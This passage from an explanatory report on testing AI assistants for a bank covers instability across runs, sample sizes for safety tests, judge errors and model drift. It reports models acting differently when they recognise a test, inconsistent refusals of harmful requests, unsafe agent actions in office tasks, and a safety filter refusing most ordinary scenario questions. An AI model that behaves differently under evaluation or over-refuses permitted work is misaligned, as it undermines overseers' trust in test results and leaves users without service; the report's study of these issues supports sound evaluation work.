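Even the steadiest models became more risk-averse as the sums grew. In another experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would have taken a guaranteed payment about 8% below the average instead of the gamble. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, this discount rose from about 5% to 15%, and for Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. Two smaller or older open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every amount.

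The prompt stated the gamble's average payout, so a failure to calculate it doesn't explain the leading models' choices. More caution with larger sums may be sensible, and many people behave the same way. But if a bank tested its assistant only on £50 complaints, even stable results would be a poor guide to how the assistant handles £50,000 ones.

Newer models may not become more stable on their own. Claude Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the study, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused the scenario about unreviewed decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but only 1% when the guarantee came first. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons, so the underlying model may be no less stable than before, but customers would still get erratic service.

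### Why agents look less steady

Temperature doesn't explain the gap between the gamble and agent results. Rabanser and colleagues mostly ran their agents at temperature 0, which should have made them look steadier than models making choices at temperature 1. The age of the models doesn't explain much either. OpenAI's full-size models had become steadier on the gamble by GPT-5.1, and the agent tests included the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

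Length is a more likely cause of instability. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of going differently, a one-step answer nearly always repeats, but about 40% of 50-step runs will differ somewhere. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) tested this with science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, sampling most of them at least 30 times. It split a model's error into bias, meaning mistakes that repeat every time, and variance, meaning mistakes that differ between runs. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy.

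The study's results on model size are harder to interpret. Larger Qwen 3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, in a noisier trend, less consistent ones on the hardest. But the study measures inconsistency as variance's share of the total error, which can rise while the variance itself falls. For programming, the study used squared error. If a model passes a test on a share p of runs, its total error is then 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the variance's share is p. When a model's pass rate improves from 60% to 90%, that share rises by the same amount, while the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09. The finding about length is stronger evidence for the bank's purposes, although the models date from 2025.

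Stability may also depend on whether the task has an answer that the model can compute. That would explain why GPT-4.1 was much steadier on the mathematics questions than on the factual ones. However, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports steady behaviour on short dilemmas that no calculation can settle. In one, a dog and a watercolour are both out in the rain, and the model has to choose which to bring under cover first. Across 262 reworded prompts, four models showed no reliable change in how often they put the dog, or its equivalent, first. That is an average, so individual answers may still have changed.

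The rule account can explain this result, because "animals before objects" is also a rule. It can also explain the results of *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which pressed four models to abandon their answers. In all four, whether the model held firm agreed only moderately across three phrasings of the same challenge, perhaps because a model under pressure has no clear rule about when to give way. But if researchers decide which tasks have a clear rule after seeing the results, the account can explain any result. To test it, they would have to identify those tasks beforehand.

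Open-ended tools probably also matter, because they give an agent many reasonable ways to proceed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes three coding agents that each ran 52 times on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. The agents did better on average with GLM-5.3 than with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, but a tester who ran each model once would have seen the smaller one do better 28% of the time. Both models improved the starting code by far more than the difference between them, so someone who just wanted better code might have been happy with either.

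Finally, the two studies measure different things. The gamble test has no wrong answers and records only where a model switches from one option to the other. The agent test scores success, and an agent looks inconsistent whenever a task is at the edge of its ability. Making the tests harder could easily make an agent's success less steady without necessarily having the same effect on a model's choices in the gamble test.

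### How much of the problem was grading?

If early studies exaggerated the instability, some of the apparent progress since then comes from better grading. Hua and colleagues made the strongest case for this in 2025. When they used a judge model to grade answers, both scores and rankings became steadier. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompt templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

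The improvement was smaller on the harder questions in GPQA Diamond, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's headline figure of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond also includes three proprietary models, and rankings are easier to reproduce when models differ widely in ability. The paper's range and standard deviation for Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge can't both be right. It reports a range of 0.17 across 12 templates and a standard deviation of 0.005, but 12 values with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. A range of 0.017 would be consistent with the reported standard deviation.

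Rigid rules didn't always make results less stable. For mathematics, the researchers used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. The instability came mostly from comparing the probabilities of the answer options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports this, reporting that scoring each option by its best paraphrase instead of its original wording brought the English and Spanish scores of several large open models closer together.

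Some sensitivity to wording remains after the grading is fixed. Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, and still found that some results changed with the wording. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. On competition mathematics, Hua and colleagues had people grade GPT-4.1-mini's answers and found that the prompt template affected correctness on 32% of 50 questions. For the same model, Faghih and colleagues found conflicting results on 7.5% of about 150 similar questions. Hua and colleagues used twelve templates, which gave more chances for an inconsistent answer than Faghih and colleagues' handful of paraphrases, and 50 questions is a small sample.

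*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures prompt sensitivity without matching answers. It estimates how combinations of words in a question contribute to a model's output, then measures how much those contributions change when the template changes slightly. Across 50 open models, this measure agreed well with how consistent the outputs were. The sensitivity it found therefore can't be the result of a strict grader, but a change inside the model doesn't always change the answer a customer sees.

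Grading is also unlikely to explain the trend across generations of OpenAI models, because Mikaelson and colleagues used the same procedure for old and new models. The newer models do seem steadier on short tasks with a clear rule.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by running both protocols on the same current models and their predecessors. They would also need to vary task length and the presence of a clear rule independently, because the gamble is short and has a clear rule, while most agent tasks are long and have no clear rule. The bank's work includes examples of all four combinations.

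| | Clear rule | No clear rule |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Is this claim above £500? | Does this customer sound vulnerable? |
| Many steps, with tools | Add up the customer's claims from five databases and compare the total with £500 | Investigate the account and decide whether the bank treated the customer fairly |

The researchers would run each model on every task repeatedly, with the same kinds of rewording, and use one measure throughout, such as how often two runs reach the same verdict. If stability depends on having a clear rule, newer models should be steady on the tasks that have one (left-hand column), including the long task. If it depends on length, they should be steady on the short tasks (top row) and erratic on the long ones (bottom row). The researchers should run the long tasks with and without open-ended tools, since the tools could also cause instability.

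The bank would learn from the result where it could safely test less. If newer models were unstable only on long investigations without a clear rule, it could test simple lookups lightly and spend most of its testing budget on the investigations.

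## How many runs does a safety test need?

An accuracy test measures how often the bank's assistant is right, while a safety test has to check whether it will ever do something the bank can't accept, such as giving a customer's address to a stranger. Suppose the assistant refuses a thief's request for an address 99% of the time. That would be an excellent accuracy score, but a thief who sends the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the address.

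An average can also hide how many prompts can produce unsafe answers. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. With five runs per prompt, 7.50% of the answers were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. In a separate test with 150 runs per prompt, the share of unsafe answers was almost the same, at 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts produced at least one. Five runs were enough to measure the average but missed about half the prompts that could produce an unsafe answer.

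### Twenty answers to each harmful request

Many safety benchmarks judge a model on one answer per request. In *The Instability of Safety* (first released in December 2025, revised in October 2026), Larsen (2026) tested whether one answer is enough. The test used 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, without the extra text that attackers add to get past a model's training. Four models answered each request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A judge model then labelled all 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or full compliance.

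Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's 20 answers that have the most common label. A request with 14 refusals, 4 partial answers and 2 compliances scores 14/20, or 0.70. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8. A "flip" is any change of label, so one answer in 20 with a different label is enough.

| Model | Flipped in 20 runs | Index below 0.8 | Flipped in 5 runs at temperature 0 | Flipped in 5 runs at temperature 1 |
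|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Many of these flips are minor. The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9%, but it falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. Stability also varied by the kind of request. About 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Inconsistent refusals to recite song lyrics are less worrying than inconsistent refusals to explain how to make a weapon.

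For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in this part of the analysis, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. A single answer matched the majority of the five answers at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

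That advice suits a tester who wants to know what a model usually does, but not one looking for rare failures, because the majority label hides them. If a model refuses a thief's request 17 times and complies 3 times, the majority label is "refusal". A tester who runs the request once and sees a refusal has matched that label, even though any one of the three compliances would give the thief what he asked for.

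### Flips that came from the judge

Some of the flips came from the judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Larsen checked this by finding requests for which a model gave five byte-identical answers at temperature 0, so any difference in their labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on one of Llama's 643 such requests and nine of Qwen 2.5's 154.

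So the judge caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. The true number could be about 51 if the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen's answers. Batch effects on the server may explain many of the other flips.

A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers from two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. Keeping only the answers on which both judges agreed lowered the flip rate for those models from 26.8% to 17.5%. It may also have removed some real flips, since judges tend to disagree about borderline answers. The instability is real but probably smaller than the headline figures. No human checked the labels, and five seeds per temperature are too few to detect a failure that happens once in 100 runs.

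The judge's accuracy matters more as failures become rarer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it answered each request once at temperature 0. But a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would, over that many samples, report a failure on 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. Someone should read the flagged answers before anyone relies on a figure like the 74%.

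Judges also miss failures. When one author checked 200 of Broadwater and Broadwater's answers by hand, the judge had caught 76% of those the author considered failures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that six leading judge models often changed their verdicts when the same answer was paraphrased or translated. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for judge errors by using some answers labelled by both a human and the judge. These show how often the judge errs in each direction, so the tester can allow for those errors in answers that only the judge has labelled.

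### Larger and newer models

Larsen's models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might be steadier. But recent tests of leading models suggest that the problem remains, at least in agents. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 110 ordinary office tasks, each with a hidden way to cause harm. In one, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent has to keep the reason off the shared calendar. Each model attempted every task five times.

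GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro for 9.1%. DeepSeek was safe at least once on 51.8% of the tasks, so on about 43% of them it was safe on some attempts and unsafe on others, and a single run could have shown either result.

These rates don't apply to office work in general, because the researchers built the set from tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had acted unsafely in two out of three runs. The judge also adds uncertainty. It agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 attempts, and the reviewers had seen its verdicts. If all its errors were random false alarms, a perfectly safe agent would pass all five attempts on only 59% of tasks.

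In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran each prompt up to 100 times on four models, including GPT-4o. Failures still occurred at temperature 0, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 runs. Broadwater concludes that small samples systematically underestimate the failure rate. They do underestimate how many prompts can fail, but not the average failure rate, because the share of unsafe answers is an unbiased estimate of that rate however few runs there are. The later figures of 7.50% and 7.54% support this.

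### Clean runs and the failures they rule out

If a failure has probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, the chance that five runs all look clean is 0.95⁵, or 77%. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| True failure rate | Chance that five runs all look clean | Clean runs needed to rule it out |
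|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. This approximation works well for large n. After five runs without a failure, the exact limit is 45%, so a tester who stops there has not ruled out a failure rate of 40%.

These numbers apply only if no run fails. A tester who accepts one failure needs 93 runs to rule out a 5% rate, and has to choose that plan in advance. Suppose the tester plans 59 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 93. An assistant can now pass with either no failures in 59 runs or one in 93, so if its true failure rate is 5%, its chance of passing rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

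An imperfect judge also raises the number of runs needed. If it catches only 76% of failures, a 1% failure rate looks like 0.76%, and the tester needs 393 clean runs instead of 299.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester is unsure whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. If the model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, the odds that the rate is 1% fall by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks are informative about common harms and nearly useless for rare ones.

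### When 299 runs are fewer than 299

The formula assumes that each run gives new information. If the bank's server is deterministic and the tester uses the same seed every time, all 299 runs produce the same answer and count as a single run.

Runs of the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the bank writes 60 messages from imaginary thieves and runs each five times, for 300 runs. If each message either always works or never does, the bank has only 60 independent results. If 1% of such messages work, the bank has a 55% chance of finding none that do. Kaur suggests dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ as an approximate correction, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. Here m is 5 and ρ is 1, which gives 300/5, or 60.

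Paraphrases of one story also form a group. If each story has ten versions and results within a story have a correlation of only 0.1, 299 messages provide about as much information as 157 independent ones.

Published results don't always let readers make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five answers per prompt, and on one of the four prompts about half the answers were affected. Readers can calculate that 1.2% of prompts failed, but not the share of answers that failed, which is closer to what users experience.

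The result also applies only to the prompts tested, and another thief may word the message differently. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Running a random sample of 299 different messages once each tests a wider range, but if the model always fails on a type of message that makes up 0.5% of the traffic, there is still a 22% chance that the sample contains no messages of that type.

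Testing agents requires further assumptions, because a tester often has to combine the risks of several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that its statistical certificates for multi-step tasks depend on assumptions that audits don't test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the results.

### Can the bank afford it?

One objection is that this many runs could cost too much. If the bank has 100 dangerous requests to test, running each one 299 times makes 29,900 runs. At 2p a run, that costs £598, which a bank can easily afford. If each run is a long investigation costing £2, the total is £59,800, and ruling out a 0.1% rate would cost about ten times as much. Checking answers by hand could cost more than running the model.

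The bank can save runs by stopping at the first failure, since it then knows it has something to fix. If the assistant fails on 5% of runs, a test of up to 59 runs ends after 19 on average. Only requests that keep passing need all 59.

The bank can also run the requests with the worst possible outcomes more often. Suppose 5 of the 100 requests could let a thief empty an account. Running those 5 requests 2,995 times each and the other 95 requests 59 times each takes 20,580 runs. That is fewer than the 29,900 needed to run every request 299 times, and it gives much stronger evidence about the five requests that matter most.

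Testers can also use fewer runs by concentrating on prompts that seem likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict which of 4,923 prompts with five clean runs would fail in the deeper test. The tenth it ranked as riskiest contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed, compared with 10% expected by chance. Picking the prompts closest in meaning to known failures worked almost as well. However, about three-quarters of the hidden failures were outside that tenth, so the method finds problems with fewer runs but doesn't show that the remaining prompts are safe. Testers also can't report the failure rate on the riskiest prompts as the overall rate.

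The bank should consider severity before instability when it divides up its runs. In Larsen's data, ranking requests by instability alone would have assigned many of the extra runs to copyright requests.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then weight each harmful answer by how probable it was under the original model compared with the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives 5 harmful answers in 500, or 1%, and each was 100 times less likely under the original, the original's estimated rate is 1 in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it needs access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents its model can't use it.

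The bank could hire skilled attackers instead. In an example from Kaur that uses invented percentages, a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If that team's campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much for a 0.1% harm rate. A real team would have to estimate its success rates by attacking models already known to be safe or unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial however many messages the attackers send, because each message depends on the answers to earlier ones.

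### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a possible test. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Suspecting a test may not have caused this difference, since an obviously dangerous task may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing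 might be correct, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

Experiments that directly change a model's recognition that it is being tested are better evidence of cause. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing written remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

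Reading a model's reasoning won't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from real conversations using the internal activations of all six open-weight models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the signal in the activations was a poor predictor of which outputs would contain one.

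More runs can't correct for an assistant that behaves differently when a message looks like a test. Suppose the assistant gives out an address in 3% of real conversations with thieves but never in conversations that look like tests. The bank could collect 2,995 clean runs and believe it had ruled out a rate of 0.1%. It would learn more from a smaller test that resembles ordinary work, with messages based on real fraud attempts and the same tools and hidden instructions as the live assistant.

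## Does a test result stay valid over time?

Suppose the bank's assistant passes every test in March. By June, the provider may have moved the model to other chips, compressed it to save money, or replaced it with a newer version without the bank noticing. The bank therefore has to decide how often to test again.

Banks have traditionally validated a model before use and then reviewed it on a fixed schedule, such as once a year. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that this practice assumes "stable, auditable outputs between periodic review cycles", and that a system which keeps retraining breaks the assumption. They imagine a hedge fund whose trading model retrains every month and relies on an outside vendor's language model. If the vendor upgrades the language model, the fund's returns could change without setting off any alarm, because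 no single component has failed. They want firms to monitor such systems continuously. Leebaert (2026), in *Continuous verification holds key to keeping AI on track*, an opinion piece for Risk.net, calls for testing decision by decision.

Periodic review has practical advantages over daily testing. A thorough test needs experts to decide the correct answers, people to read the flagged outputs and perhaps a team to attack the assistant, and no bank can arrange all that every day. Daily tests have to be simpler, and they produce false alarms that staff must investigate. How often the bank should test therefore depends partly on how often the assistant changes.

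### Does quality vary with the time of day?

Providers could plausibly sacrifice quality when their servers are busy, for example by sending some requests to a compressed version of the model. Tschisgale and Wulff looked for signs of this in a fixed version of GPT-4o. They gave it the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, at temperature 1. The 6,930 answers scored an average of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no upward or downward trend.

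The researchers averaged each set of ten scores and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves of different lengths. Six waves passed their significance test, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages and a swing of 0.14 between the best and worst times. No peak appeared at exactly 24 hours, which the researchers attribute to a daily rhythm that changes over the week. They acknowledge that they tested only one model on one question and can't show that server load caused the cycles.

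The cycles may well be noise. The analysis tested nearly 90 frequencies at the 5% level and six passed, when about four would be expected to pass by chance. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of about 0.0068 (0.26²/10) even if the model never changed. The published figures imply that the averages had a variance of about 0.0069, so the time of day could explain almost none of it.

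The researchers advise testers to spread their runs evenly over at least a full week. This takes little effort and also helps catch faults that come and go.

### Faults in the serving software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a drop in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three such faults. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made the error more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

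The company's own checks missed the problem. It ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to a small group first, but Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the scores didn't reflect what users were reporting. A bank running its own tests would also have struggled to detect the routing error. When the error affected 0.8% of requests, 50 independent runs had only a 33% chance of including a misrouted request. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same server, so one tester could have seen the fault repeatedly while another never saw it.

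Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and to make them more sensitive. Its experience supports continuous testing, but running the old evaluations more often would have achieved little.

### Different hosts for the same model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model with its own choice of software, settings and number format. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the outputs of 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 with outputs from the weights Meta had released. Eleven versions differed detectably, some by as much as a different model would.

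Compression is one likely cause. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, although the paper elsewhere gives the gap as 12.5 points. The six versions in a compressed 8-bit format averaged 9 points below the 13 in a 16-bit format, and also scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500, a much larger test.

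The serving program can affect test results even when the weights stay the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on six programs, with the same GPU, a temperature of zero and one request at a time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems on the reference program but 61.9% on Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Without Ollama, the gap between the best and worst programs shrinks from 16.6 points to about 5. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) reports that, in its own tests, Ollama loaded a different weight file from the other programs, so comparisons involving Ollama need particular care.

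Pape and colleagues also found that the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 points between programs. A bank that tests a model for safety on its own machines can't assume that the result applies to a hosted version.

A bank also cannot assume that a better host improves every task. In July 2026, *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reran Llama 3 8B on a second host, which also used a more precise number format. When the prompt included examples, accuracy at sorting IT tickets rose from 25.5% to 40.9%, partly because fewer answers were unreadable. Without examples, accuracy fell from 37.8% to 31.9%. Retesting only one of these prompts would have misled a bank about the other.

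Developers have begun checking hosts themselves. Users of the Kimi models reported odd benchmark scores, and *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the models' Chinese developer, traces many of these to wrong sampling settings. The developer then found "widespread" differences between hosts, and it now publishes tests for them. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

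### Changes under the same name

Providers can also change a model without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so they compared each day's averages with the next day's.

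They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that average rate, a model would have about a 58% chance of changing at least once between annual reviews. But the rate varied widely by provider. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. By the rule of three, OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

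The researchers flagged only large shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones. Providers also gave them little confirmation. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. One of the unchanged OpenAI endpoints was the version of GPT-4o that Tschisgale and Wulff tested. This is evidence against a lasting change during their study, but comparing daily averages would have hidden any daily cycle.

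*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method from the same team that needs only the model's output. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, so that a tiny change to the model makes it produce one of them nearly every time. The team found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. A customer who missed the notice would have kept requesting the old model and received answers from the new one. The 53 endpoints were mostly cheap ones, so leading providers may make fewer changes.

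A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. In three incidents in 2025, people on X used a version of xAI's Grok whose hidden instructions had been altered. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Retraining with a different seed

A bank that retrains its own model with the same data and code can get a model that behaves differently. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed used in training. The models in each group scored almost equally on the ordinary test set but varied much more on harder tests. For example, models that detect eye disease differed in how well they handled images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They called this problem underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training data and do equally well on the ordinary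 test. The seed partly determines which of these models the developer gets.

McCoy, Min and Linzen had found an extreme case in language a year earlier. They trained 100 versions of the BERT model, all of which scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a standard test of whether one sentence implies another. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

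More recent evidence is somewhat reassuring. For the PolyPythias project, published in 2025, van der Wal and colleagues trained small language models of five sizes with several seeds each. Training went much the same way whatever the seed, apart from a few outliers. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and repeating the experiment with a leading model would be very expensive.

Suppose the bank retrains its assistant every month and tests it on 1,000 complaints, 20 of which mention a bereavement. January's version gets 18 of those 20 right and February's gets 6, while results on the other 980 stay the same. The overall score falls by 1.2 percentage points, which the bank could easily overlook. The bank needs separate results for rare but important groups, with enough complaints in each to measure accuracy.

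Retraining also gives Aldridge and Krawciw their strongest argument. A bank that retrains its model monthly uses twelve different models a year, and an annual review tests only one.

### Running a drift check

A drift check compares the assistant's current answers with those it gave when it last passed a full test. The bank chooses a fixed set of reference complaints, say 20, and saves their exact text, the hidden instructions and the settings. The set should include a few complaints on which the assistant is almost evenly split, because small changes to the model affect those answers most. The bank then runs each complaint 50 times, starting a fresh conversation for every run and spreading the runs over a week, at about seven a day. It repeats these runs every month with the same complaints.

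Suppose one complaint gets 46 yeses and 4 noes in March, then 38 yeses and 12 noes in April. The bank can use a permutation test, a kind of two-sample test, to check whether chance could explain the difference. The bank pools all 100 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 50 and counts the noes in each. Over thousands of shuffles, the groups differ by eight or more noes about 5.4% of the time. So although the number of noes tripled, the result is only weak evidence of a change.

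The bank must also allow for testing 20 complaints at once. If it raises an alarm whenever a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm each month could be as high as 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each complaint and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm each month. The complaint in the example would then need 18 noes in April to raise an alarm. Over twelve monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm could still reach about 46%.

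Such a strict threshold misses real changes. If the assistant's true rate of noes on this complaint rose from 8% to 20%, the chance of seeing 18 or more noes in 50 runs would be less than 1%. The bank should therefore also run one test on all 20 complaints together. For this test, it measures how far the share of yeses has moved on each complaint, ignoring the direction, and averages the 20 figures. It then shuffles the answers within each complaint to see how large an average chance would produce. This test is better than the separate tests at detecting a small shift across many complaints, but worse at detecting a large shift in one.

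Both tests depend on the original runs. If March's 50 runs happened to include unusually few noes, every later month would look worse. Running each complaint 500 times in March would make this less likely. At 2p a run, that would cost £200, and each monthly check would cost £20.

The bank should confirm an alarm with new runs before acting on it. At each check, the team's output-only method collects three answers to each nearly tied prompt. If two first tokens are exactly tied, all three answers will start with the same one 25% of the time by chance, which could look like a change. The researchers therefore counted a change only if the shift lasted at least four days.

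Even a confirmed alarm doesn't show that the assistant has become worse. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traces one host's unusual results to a missing space at the start of each answer. Chauvin and colleagues therefore propose using their hourly check to trigger fuller tests. The check would cost about $0.14 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned the probabilities it needs.

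### When to repeat the full test

A drift check covers only its reference prompts, so some changes justify a full retest even if it raises no alarm. A sensible policy for the bank would be:

| What has changed | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| The model version, or the model behind the old name | Full retest |
| The host or the number format | Full retest |
| The training, even with the same data and code | Full retest |
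| The hidden instructions, tools or escalation rules | Full retest |
| The answers in a drift check, confirmed by new runs | Full retest |
| The provider's chips or serving software | Immediate drift check, then a full retest if it confirms a change |
| Nothing that the bank knows of | Monthly drift check and annual full retest |

If a full retest after every retraining costs too much, the bank should retrain less often. The bank still needs the annual retest when the model stays the same, because customers change. A new type of fraud, for example, may produce complaints unlike any in the reference set.

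The bank can follow most of this policy only if it learns about the changes. It controls its own instructions and training, but it needs a contract requiring the provider to announce new versions, number formats and serving software in advance. The monthly check then serves mainly to catch changes the provider fails to announce or doesn't know about.

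## Who should do the testing?

The bank could test the assistant itself, rely on the developer's tests, hire an outside firm or leave the job to a regulator. The developer has the best access to the model and the strongest reason to want it to pass. Other testers are more independent but usually have less access, and most arguments about who should test are about how to weigh access against independence.

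### The case for each tester

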